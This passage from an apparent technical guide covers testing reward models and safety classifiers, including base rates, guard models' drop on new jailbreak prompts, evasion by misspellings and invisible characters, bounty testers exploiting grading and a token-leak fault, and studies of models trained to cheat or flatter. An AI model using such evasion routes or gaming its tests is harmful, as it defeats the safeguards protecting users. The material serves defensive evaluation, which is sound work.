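Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy counts an item as correct not only when the better response scores highest, but also when all the worse responses score below the policy's average reward for that prompt. Take an item on which the reward model gives 0.2 to the better response and 0.4 to the worse one:

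| Policy's average reward for the prompt | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Wrong | Correct |
| 0.3 | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first row, training will push the policy away from both responses, so their order hardly matters. In the second row, training will favour the worse response over the better one.

If the test responses come from much weaker language models than the policy, nearly all of them may score below the policy's average. A reward model could then get an almost perfect score under the new rule without ranking any of the responses correctly. The test therefore needs responses about as good as the policy's own.

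Shang and colleagues tested the measure with 13 public reward models and four policies of one to three billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each policy three times with each reward model and again used ArmoRM to measure true quality. They also calculated the regret from choosing the most accurate reward model, which is how far its gain falls short of the largest gain from any of the 13, as a percentage of that largest gain. If the best reward model improves the policy by 0.50 and the chosen one by 0.40, the regret is 20%.

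Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the policy's improvement than ordinary accuracy did, and usually led to lower regret. Giving less weight to responses that the policy rarely writes didn't consistently help. None of the correlations reached 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. Harm-aware accuracy is probably worth calculating, since it needs only some extra sampling from the policy, but it can't replace a training run.

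### Why the studies disagree

The reported correlations range from below zero to 0.87, but the studies measured quite different things.

| Study | Reward models | How the policy used them | Measure of true quality | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113, from poor to excellent | Best-of-16 | Seven evaluations | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with random label errors | Best-of-N | Another of the ten | 0.75 |
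| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Another of the ten | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 leading public models | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 on the best test |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 public models | Reinforcement learning | ArmoRM | Below 0.4 |

The range of reward models explains part of the difference. It is easier to tell excellent reward models from terrible ones than to rank several good ones. If a correlation is $r$ over a wide range, and a shortlist has only a fraction $u$ of the original spread in accuracy, the expected correlation within the shortlist is

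$$\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

provided that the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. With $r = 0.87$ and a third of the spread, this gives 0.51. Someone choosing among five strong finalists should expect a figure more like that than 0.87, even for best-of-N.

How well accuracy predicts outcomes also depends on the kind of error. Wen and colleagues swapped labels at random, which mostly makes a reward model less certain. Suppose people prefer response A to B 90% of the time. If a fifth of the labels are swapped at random, 74% of them will still rank A above B. The Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still ranks above B, and more data would make that ranking more reliable. If labellers always prefer the longer response, more data can't fix the error, and a policy can easily exploit it. Real reward models have systematic errors like this, so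 accuracy probably predicts their outcomes less well than it did in this experiment.

This may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about which responses to use when testing reward models. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on responses from the policy they would be used with. Razin and colleagues found that reward models gave poor results when their accuracy was high on other responses but low on the policy's own. Random label errors lower accuracy on every kind of response, so any responses would reveal them. The reward models in the second study had learned from different responses, and their accuracy depended on which responses they were tested on.

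The learning method is another difference. Best-of-N with a small N keeps the policy close to its ordinary output and uses only the order of the scores. In the PPE study, DPO used rankings of 16 responses from the original model, so the reward models never scored the unusual responses that a changing policy might write. Frick and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to PPO.

Finally, most of these studies trained a policy on one reward model and treated another reward model's scores as the true measure of its quality. This makes hundreds of training runs practical, but if the two reward models share a flaw, a policy that exploits it will appear to have improved. Shang and colleagues found similar trends when they measured quality with a different reward model and with a GPT model, so their low correlations don't depend only on ArmoRM. But all of these measures are language models,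 and they could all favour longer or more confident answers.

### Running a small trial

Since none of these tests reliably ranks good reward models, a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should try the finalists on a small scale. A reasonable procedure is:

1. **Choose the policy.** Use the policy that the reward model will train, or a smaller one with the same base model and later training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence, so a small policy may show roughly when to stop. It is a less reliable guide to which reward model to choose, because the best one can change with the policy.
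2. **Narrow the field with best-of-N.** Draw 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts from the intended use, let every candidate choose, and calculate its share of the possible improvement. Keep two or three finalists, and prefer those built on the policy's own lineage.
3. **Train with each finalist.** Use the same prompts and settings for all of them, and repeat each run with about three random seeds. The PPO settings that Malik and colleagues used, a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ that falls to zero and a drift penalty of 0.05, are a possible starting point for a model with 8 billion parameters. Include the untrained policy and the current reward model in the comparison.
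4. **Train for long enough.** Save the policy at regular intervals and continue at least as far as the planned full run, measured by KL divergence. A shorter trial favours reward models that give fast early gains.
5. **Measure quality independently.** Have people compare responses without knowing which policy wrote them, or use tasks with answers that a program can check. The prompts should be new. Another reward model can help to track progress, but it shouldn't decide the result, especially if it shares a base model or training data with a finalist.
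6. **Decide in advance when to stop.** One workable rule is to stop when independent quality has fallen at two checkpoints in a row while the reward keeps rising, or when the policy reaches the planned distance.

In this invented trial, people compare 400 responses from each checkpoint with responses from the untrained policy:

| Training steps | Reward gain with A | Wins with A | Reward gain with B | Wins with B |
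|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.5 | 55% |
| 400 | 1.3 | 62% | 0.9 | 60% |
| 600 | 1.7 | 57% | 1.2 | 64% |
| 800 | 2.0 | 51% | 1.4 | 64% |

After 200 steps A leads by 5 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the lead could be luck. By 800 steps B leads by 13 points, which is very unlikely to be luck. The reward gains don't help in choosing between them, because each reward model scores the policy it trained, and A's gain is larger throughout, even when B leads.

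If the full run will last 800 steps, B is clearly the better choice. If the developer can stop at the best checkpoint, the comparison is 62% against 64%, and 400 comparisons are too few to tell which policy is better. B is still the safer choice, because its policy stays good over a wider range of stopping points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one policy truly beats the other 55% of the time, the developer would need nearly 800 direct comparisons. If the developer used the trial to pick the best of several checkpoints, the final figure for the winner should come from new prompts.

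## Testing a safety classifier on the traffic it will meet

A safety classifier acts directly on requests and responses, so a developer can test it in use without first training another model. But real traffic rarely resembles a test set. Test sets often contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones, while most services receive very few harmful requests. Some of the people who send harmful requests are also trying to avoid detection.

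### Precision when harm is rare

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million requests, it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags are correct, so its precision is about 9%. Its precision would be 99% on a test set where half the items are harmful.

Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports that the prompt-injection detector had 91.59% precision, 99.74% recall and 95.25% accuracy on 20,000 prompts from datasets it hadn't trained on. These figures imply that about half the prompts were attacks and that the detector flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. In a service where one request in 1,000 is an attack, only about 1% of the requests it flagged would be attacks.

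Rare harm can also reverse the order of two candidates. In this invented example, A has the higher F1 on a balanced test set and B has the higher F1 in use:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| F1 when half the items are harmful | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| F1 when one item in 1,000 is harmful | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Harmful requests flagged, per million requests | 980 | 900 |
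| Harmless requests flagged, per million requests | 19,980 | 999 |

The last two rows are more useful than either F1 score. A catches 80 more harmful requests than B but flags 18,981 more harmless ones, or about 237 for each extra harmful request it catches. That would be a bad trade for a homework chatbot. It might be acceptable if a missed request could help someone make a weapon, or if a flag only leads to a second check.

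A may also do better than B with a stricter cut-off, so it is fairer to set both classifiers to a false positive rate that is acceptable for the service and then compare their recall. Measuring that rate accurately takes many harmless items. At a rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 harmless items produces one false alarm on average, which is too few to distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.2%. With 100,000, the developer would expect about 100 false alarms, give or take 10.

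### Choosing the cut-off on separate data

To set the cut-off, the developer can score a large sample of ordinary traffic and find the score that only 0.1% of it exceeds. The developer then measures recall at that cut-off on harmful items that were not used to choose it. Even with 20,000 harmless conversations, the cut-off depends on the 20 with the highest scores, so the true false positive rate could be between about 0.06% and 0.15%.

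A system with several classifiers needs a cut-off for each. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic set the cut-offs for a system that blocks help with chemical weapons. One classifier reads the request and another reads the response as the language model writes it. The researchers tried many pairs of cut-offs and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on false positives. For example, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public dataset.

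Some papers instead report the highest F1 that any cut-off achieves on the test set. The winner's curse applies to that number, and a service can't choose its cut-off this way because it doesn't have the labels. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) presents a small detector for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The detector's F1 on 50 prompts was about 0.77 at the default cut-off of 0.5, and trying other cut-offs on the same prompts raised it to 0.92. The paper warns against tuning the cut-off on a final test set, and it also reports results on 200 other prompts, half of them harmful.

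The highest F1 there, again across all cut-offs, was 0.714, at a cut-off that flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. Even a classifier with random scores would have a highest F1 of at least 0.667 on a half-harmful set, because the lowest cut-off flags every prompt.

### A 57-point drop on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. All nine models with published scores for both sets did worse on the new one. These are five of them:

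| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Harmless prompts correctly passed, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

With 145 prompts, the 95% interval for Qwen3Guard's 33.8% runs from about 26% to 42%, and the drop of 57.2 points could be from 49 to 65. Chance in the selection of prompts can't explain a drop that large. But more than half of the new prompts belong to two of the study's categories, so the interval doesn't show how the model would do on other kinds of attack.

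The two sets also have different proportions of harmful prompts, about 62% in the public set and 93% in the new one. This difference doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because the published totals imply that its recall fell from about 90% on the harmful public prompts to between 29% and 36% on the harmful new ones. It does favour the last two models in the table, which get more than a third of harmless prompts wrong. Those errors lower their scores much less on the new set, which has only ten harmless prompts and where flagging everything would score 93%.

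Recall on new prompts, at an acceptable false positive rate, is a better measure of a guard model than how little its score drops on those prompts. Young argues that developers should judge guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and ranks Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B first because its score fell by only 6.5 points. But random guessing would rank even higher, since it scores 50% on both sets and so doesn't drop at all. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B looks like the most interesting candidate, although its lead over Qwen3Guard on the new set is only 19 prompts.

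Qwen3Guard's drop may be due to contamination, since its developers could have trained on the public prompts, some of which date from 2022. Young raises this possibility but says the results can't prove it. The model could also have learned a shortcut by picking up what public attack prompts usually look like, without having seen these ones.

The new prompts may also be harder, or require a different judgement. Every model did worse on them, including those with poor scores on the public set, and the prompts' author designed them around attacks that seemed likely to succeed. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but this shows only that they applied the study's definition of harm consistently. At least one published example is a question that many services would want their chatbot to answer.

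Harder prompts probably account for part of the drop, since they would affect all nine models, but they don't easily explain why the model that led on public prompts finished behind four others on the new ones. A developer could separate the causes by writing new prompts in the style of the public ones. If Qwen3Guard still catches about 90% of them, its high score on the public prompts didn't depend on memorising them, and the drop comes from the kind of prompt. If it catches far fewer, contamination becomes much more likely.

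### A perfect score and a zero

Protect AI's detector showed a more extreme contrast when Neves and colleagues ran it on the same two sets as their own detector in the GuardNet paper. Its F1 was 1.000 on the 50 prompts and 0.000 on the 200. They conclude that it had memorised attacks. They describe the 200 prompts as unseen, whereas a language model wrote the 50 and may have reproduced attacks that were already public.

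However, the 200 prompts come from JBB-Behaviors, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Young describes prompts from this benchmark as direct requests for harmful content. Protect AI built its detector to find injected instructions, and according to its model card, it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A plain request for malware contains no injected instruction, so a detector of injected instructions is right to pass it. The same mismatch of definitions probably contributed to Llama Guard's F1 of 0.

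The reported F1 of zero also can't be the highest F1 over all cut-offs, as the paper's table labels it, because flagging every prompt would have given 0.667. The detector's AUROC on these prompts was 0.600, with a standard error of about 0.04. It therefore ranked harmful requests above harmless ones slightly more often than chance, but nearly all the scores fell below whatever cut-offs the researchers tried.

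Other results are mixed on whether a mismatch of definitions explains the detector's performance. Majhi and colleagues tested an injection detector from Protect AI, possibly a different version, and its F1 fell from 0.721 on a mixture of sources to 0.004 on a set that includes JBB-Behaviors. The drop fits that explanation, since the second set has many plain harmful requests. But the 50 prompts in the GuardNet paper included jailbreaks as well as injections, and the detector caught the jailbreaks too, even though its stated purpose is to detect injections.

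There is also some evidence that the detector misses injections from unfamiliar sources. *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, the model card of a later detector built on it, reports that the original had a recall of 36.7% on another prompt-injection test, which works out at 22 of 60 attacks. An individual developer's model card is weak evidence, and the test may define injection more broadly.

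A difference in definitions is probably enough to explain the zero, so it is weak evidence about memorization. Testing for memorization would require writing new injections and checking whether the detector catches them. New plain requests for harmful content would be a useful control, because a sound injection detector should let them through.

### New sources and altered text

Majhi and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar sources more directly. They collected jailbreak prompts from nine public sources and trained several classifiers on them. In one test they mixed all the sources before splitting the data, and in another they trained on four sources and tested on the other five. They also altered the mixed test prompts with misspellings, character substitutions and invisible characters. The middle column gives recall because 97% of the prompts from new sources are harmful, which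 makes F1 misleading.

| Classifier | F1, same sources | Recall, new sources | F1, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, based on word frequencies | 0.968 | 26.0% | 0.948 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 47.9% | 0.684 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.974 | 66.5% | 0.687 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 97.5% | 0.927 |

On familiar sources, all four classifiers scored within 1.4 points of each other. On new sources, Gemma caught more than twice as many attacks as LightGBM, but LightGBM did far better on altered text. Someone choosing by the "same sources" column would see neither difference. The word-frequency classifiers also passed 72% of the harmful prompts from new sources with high confidence, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger classifier would have missed all of those prompts.

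Mamba looks best overall, but the comparison may not be fair. Its training included altered text, and the paper seems to use one version of the model for all three tests. If that version was trained on the mixed data, it had already seen many prompts from the sources that were meant to be new. This could make a large difference, since Gemma's F1 on those sources was 0.795 after training without them and 0.997 after training on the mixed data, which should contain about 70% of the same test prompts.

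A classifier can also produce more false positives on data from unfamiliar sources. Protect AI reports that its detector had a precision of 99.92% on its evaluation dataset, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.08%. On datasets the detector hadn't trained on, the implied rate was about 9%, roughly a hundred times as high. Testing on a random split of familiar data would not have revealed this increase.

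When the guard model is a language model, the wording around the prompt can also affect its accuracy. Young gave five guard models the same test prompts inside seven different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five but also had the largest drop on new prompts, which counts against the paper's suggestion that this kind of stability may indicate how well a model generalises. A developer should therefore measure stability across templates and performance on new prompts separately.

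### Running it silently on real traffic

The most direct way to measure false alarms is a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores real traffic but its verdicts don't affect users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a newer Anthropic system designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe (a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations) checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Refusal then depends on the two scores combined.

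From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those flags may have been correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that it flagged by mistake. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with three earlier systems:

| System | Refusals in production | Serious failures that testers found | Testers' attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for requests and responses | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
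| One classifier that reads request and response together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with the probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The researchers set the cut-offs of the top two systems so that each refused 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. In production, both refused a smaller share of conversations, but one refused nearly twice as many as the other. A developer should therefore adjust the cut-off after a trial on the service's own traffic.

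The paper emphasises that 0.05% is much lower than the 0.38% reported in 2025. The 2025 figure was the increase in refusals for a different version with different rules, measured on 5,000 conversations. That increase was about 19 conversations, so the true value could have been roughly 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points. The previous generation's production rate of 0.073% is a better comparison, and it makes the improvement look much smaller.

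An average over all traffic can also hide a problem for particular users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions. Chemistry students may send only a small share of the traffic, so a developer should label a separate sample of their requests.

Misses are much harder to measure than false alarms, because most unflagged requests are harmless. Suppose a trial covers a million requests and the classifier flags 500. Reviewers label 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring requests below the cut-off and find 5 harmful ones, which suggests about 50 misses in that group. They then label 2,000 of the remaining 989,500 and find none. By the rule of three, that remainder could still contain nearly 1,500 misses. Labelling requests just below the cut-off is worthwhile, but it won't find attacks that score far below it.

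### Paying people to break it

Paid testers can look for those attacks. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a domain. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten target questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

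That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for use in a product. The much lower refusal rate in the 2025 paper came from a later version, which the testers hadn't attacked. A developer needs to measure attack resistance and refusal rate on the same version, because a classifier can resist almost any attack by refusing a lot.

The testers also found faults outside the classifier. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the automatic grading, for example with long answers that earned points but were not very useful to an attacker. One apparent success came from a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. Young found another kind of fault in two guard models, which sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. Testers should therefore attack the complete service, including how it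 responds when a classifier's output is not a valid classification.

In the 2026 comparison, the final system had the lowest rate of serious failures, with one found in 198,000 attempts. This is encouraging but far from conclusive. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found 3.7 failures on average in that many attempts, and would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the final system is safer than the two-stage system without the probe is weaker still. The systems also guarded different language models, and the questions and payments changed between tests.

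How hard a system seems to be to break also depends on who is trying. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort. A report that nobody broke a classifier should therefore describe the testers' tools and their knowledge of the system, as well as the number of attempts.

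### Watching it after release

Traffic changes after release, so the developer has to keep measuring. At a million requests a day and a flag rate of 0.05%, the classifier will flag about 500 requests a day, and chance alone will move that number by up to about 45 on most days. A jump to 700 needs an explanation, and reviewers can look for one by labelling 200 of the flagged requests and comparing them with an earlier sample. If the share that is harmful has fallen from 40% to 20%, the classifier is probably flagging some new kind of harmless request.

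A successful new attack may not change the flag rate, because the classifier lets it through. The developer should therefore keep paying people to attack the classifier after release, give outsiders a way to report failures, and regularly label some of the requests that score just below the cut-off. Running a fixed set of known harmful requests through the live service every day also helps, because a sudden fall in recall on that set usually means something in the software has broken.

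An update to the guarded language model can also affect the classifier. Anthropic's probe reads that model's internal activations, so a new version of the model may shift the probe's scores even if the probe is unchanged. After such an update, the developer should set the cut-off again and repeat the silent trial before using the classifier to refuse anything.

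## After a failed test: train on it, draw another candidate or combine several

Suppose the leading reward model fails a check because it repeatedly scores long wrong answers above short right ones. The developer can train the model on the failures, discard it and draw another candidate, or combine it with other models in the hope that they don't share the fault. Each choice affects what a later pass on the same test would mean.

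| Choice | What happens to the model | What a later pass on the same test means |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the test | Training changes the model until it passes | Possibly very little, because the model may have learned the test and kept the fault |
| Draw another candidate | A different model takes its place | Nearly as much as before, although repeated draws inflate the winning score |
| Combine several models | Its score becomes one of several | As much as before, unless the developer used this test to pick the members |

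### Why a pass means less after training on the test

Researchers in AI alignment debated the first two choices in 2025. They had in mind tests of whether a whole AI system has the goals its developers intended, but the arithmetic is the same for reward models and safety classifiers. Suppose 10% of a developer's candidates are good, meaning that they have the intended property. The test passes 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates:

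| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Bad | 90 | 810 | 900 |

A developer who discards failures and keeps the first candidate that passes has a 50% chance of getting a good one, up from 10%. This takes between five and six candidates on average, because only 18% pass.

Suppose the developer trains every failing candidate until it passes. If a small change is enough to get a bad model through the test, training may well make that change without removing the fault. For example, the reward model that prefers long answers might learn to recognise the format of the test items and still prefer long answers everywhere else. In the worst case, all 900 bad candidates eventually pass, and the chance that a passing candidate is good stays at 10%.

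A French test that consists of translating one sentence has the same weakness. It works fairly well on strangers in the street, but not on people who saw the sentence beforehand and looked up the translation.

One objection is that the real numbers may be much worse. If only 1% of candidates are good, and good ones are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a candidate that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. Supporters of drawing again accept this and say their argument holds only with a reasonably good test and a training method that sometimes produces a good candidate.

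The limits on repeated scoring still apply when developers draw another candidate, because they use earlier scores to decide what to try next. But a few scores reveal far less about the test than training on its items does.

### When all the candidates share a fault

The calculation assumes that each candidate has its own 10% chance of being good, but candidates with the same base model and training data will often be good or bad together. In the extreme case, a training recipe has a 10% chance of producing only good models and otherwise produces only bad ones. If its first candidate fails the test and its second passes, the two results cancel out, and the chance that the passing candidate is good is back to 10%. If three candidates fail before one passes, that chance is about 0.1%.

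A new random seed is a poor response to a shortcut that the model learned from the training data. Before drawing another candidate, the developer should run the other candidates on the items that the top-scoring one failed. If most of them pass, the next candidate may be fine. If they all fail, the developer needs different data or a different base model.

Failed candidates can also help to compare recipes. Suppose 12 of 20 candidates from recipe A pass, and 3 of 20 from recipe B. With the same error rates as before, the developer would estimate that 62.5% of A's candidates are good and 6.25% of B's. A passing candidate from A then has about a 94% chance of being good, and one from B about a 38% chance. Samples of 20 give only rough estimates, but the developer would clearly do better to draw again from A than to keep the first candidate that passes from either recipe.

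### Adding a second test

A second test with the same error rates can raise the chance from 50% to 90%, or not at all. It depends on how often the two tests make the same mistakes:

| How often the second test repeats a mistake of the first | Good candidates that pass both | Bad candidates that pass both | Chance that a candidate passing both is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (independent errors) | 81 | 9 | 90% |
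| Half the time | 85 | 45 | 65% |
| Always | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Two sets of pairs from the same source, labelled by the same language model, will probably miss many of the same faults. A set of pairs and a small policy trial with human judges should have fewer missed faults in common.

The developer can measure the overlap by planting faults. For example, they could train some reward models on labels that always favour the longer response and others on labels that favour confident wording, then see which faults each test misses. They could also train a faulty model to pass one test and check whether the other still detects the fault. Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, so this gives only a rough estimate.

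### When training on the test is the better choice

The case for training on a test starts from the same rule of probability:

$$\text{odds of good after a pass} = \text{odds of good before the test} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})}$$

In the first example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the fraction is 9, which gives even odds. Training on the test usually makes the fraction smaller, because more bad models pass. But it may also turn some bad models into good ones, which raises the odds before the test. Critics of the argument for drawing again point out that both effects count. These invented figures show how either choice can win:

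| | Good before the test | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Chance that a passing candidate is good | Candidates needed for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw again | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train on the test, with a large benefit | 60% | 95% | 80% | 64% | 1.1 |
| Train on the test, with a smaller benefit | 30% | 95% | 80% | 34% | 1.2 |

With these pass rates, training is the better choice if it makes more than about 46% of candidates good. It also needs fewer candidates, which matters a lot if the developer can do only one or two training runs. Training could even leave bad models more likely to pass than good ones, in which case the developer would do better to ignore the test.

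The choice of training data probably matters more than the decision to retrain. Training on fifty failed test items may teach a reward model only those fifty answers. Training on thousands of new pairs in which the right answer is short is more likely to change its general preference for length, and the developer can keep the original fifty items for testing. Bukharin and colleagues' retraining on failures and Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty both helped somewhat beyond the training examples.

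The developer still needs at least one test that wasn't used in training, preferably of a different kind. Without one, they can't tell whether training brought the large benefit in the table or the smaller one.

### Whether a higher score means a lower risk

Drawing again helps only if candidates with higher scores are less likely to be bad. Africa and Mani (2026) prove a general version of this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, for a developer who draws several candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. If the probability of a bad trait falls steadily as the score rises, selecting this way makes the trait less likely, and drawing more candidates strengthens the effect. If the probability rises with the score, it makes the trait more likely, and if the probability is the same at every score, it has no effect.

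The slope is very steep in the first example, where 99% of failing candidates are bad but only 50% of passing ones are. Africa and Mani found much flatter slopes. They trained language models to have faults such as agreeing with users' wrong answers or cheating on tasks. The models wrote several responses to each prompt, and a program scored the responses by measures such as the model's own confidence. For most combinations of fault and measure, the share of bad responses varied by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. In one case it ranged from 47% to 56%, so choosing by score could not have brought the share much below 47%.

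They also trained the models further on the chosen responses. This often changed how common the fault was, but choosing among responses seemed to contribute little. In a test on cheating, training on a single response with no choice worked about as well as, or better than, training on one chosen from up to 16.

Agreeing with wrong answers, however, became more common when the researchers trained models on chosen or revised responses, but not when they used one unselected response per prompt. It also became more common when the Llama-based Skywork V2, a leading reward model, chose the responses, although this reduced some other faults in the experiment.

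Africa and Mani chose among the responses of one model, not among trained reward models, and most of their scores weren't designed to detect the faults, so their results don't show that tests of reward models also have flat slopes. The proof does apply to trained models if the draws are independent, so a developer should check the slope instead of assuming it. Checking it takes many candidates. With 120 reward models, about half of which have the fault, the difference in fault rates between the top 60 and the bottom 60 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a slope as flat as the one in the example would be hard to detect.

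### A simulation of repeated selection

Developers often build new candidates from the last winner, so a fault that the test misses can carry over from one generation to the next. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explores this with a computer simulation. It contains no trained language models, and its results depend on these assumptions:

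- Each simulated model holds a fixed number of "beliefs". Every belief has a test signal, which raises or lowers the model's test score, and a true value, which is its effect in the world.
- In the simplest version, signal and value follow normal distributions with a correlation $\rho$, which represents how well the test measures what matters.
- Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation. True value has no direct effect on copying.
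- In some versions, the copies randomly swap a few beliefs for new ones, much as further training might change a real model.

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it is harmful but raises the test score, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. When $\rho$ was 0, about 25% of beliefs should have been deceptive at the start, and an average of 35% were at the end. When $\rho$ was 1, none were. The final test scores were about the same in both cases, between 0.39 and 0.43, so someone who saw only the scores couldn't have told a perfect test ($\rho = 1$) from a useless one ($\rho = 0$).

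Random swaps raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96 under strong selection, but the average true value stayed slightly below zero. Making the test track true value better over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs didn't reduce that share by itself, and true value fell. Combining all three changes worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value without lowering the test score. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

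In a version with three groups of beliefs, Eicher started with 10% of beliefs in a harmful group and ended with 32% deceptive beliefs. But the 32% includes harmful, high-scoring beliefs from the other two groups, so the two figures aren't comparable and the real growth was probably smaller.

The simulation also treats beliefs as separate items whose effects add up, and assumes that all evaluators are alike. It shows how selection on an imperfect test could preserve faults over many generations, but not how often this happens to real models.

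### Combining the scores of several reward models

A developer can use an ensemble of several reward models instead of picking one, and combine their scores for each response. The combined score is usually the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score when the models disagree.

Take the earlier reward model that gives 1 to a correct answer and, because of a flaw, 3 to a response that just repeats the question. Suppose it belongs to an ensemble of five, and that members without the flaw give 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the repeated question. The correct answer scores 1 under all three rules, so the ensemble prefers the repeated question whenever that scores above 1:

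| Members with the flaw | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Taking the minimum score looks safest here, but if one member wrongly gives a good answer a very low score, the ensemble will reject that answer even if the other four members score it correctly.

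Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how well ensembles work. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, each with a different random seed. From each language model they then trained five reward models per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Because training on pairs determines only the differences between scores, they added a small penalty to keep the scores centred near zero. Without it, an ensemble's minimum score could depend on which model's scores happened to be lower overall.

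The 25 reward models had very similar accuracy on held-out pairs, but two that came from different original language models picked a different best-of-16 response more than half the time. The researchers then used ensembles of five to choose summaries, and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy:

| Largest reward models, best-of-N on summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
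| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five built on the same language model | 87.3% |
| Five built on different language models | 90% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model also rated the ensembles above single reward models. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse.

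Ensembles didn't prevent faults that all the members shared. For example, when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot with an ensemble, about half its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and included fewer numbers.

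### How many independent opinions an ensemble contains

More recent work measures how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula from statistics. If $J$ judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation $\rho$, their mean is as precise as the mean of

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

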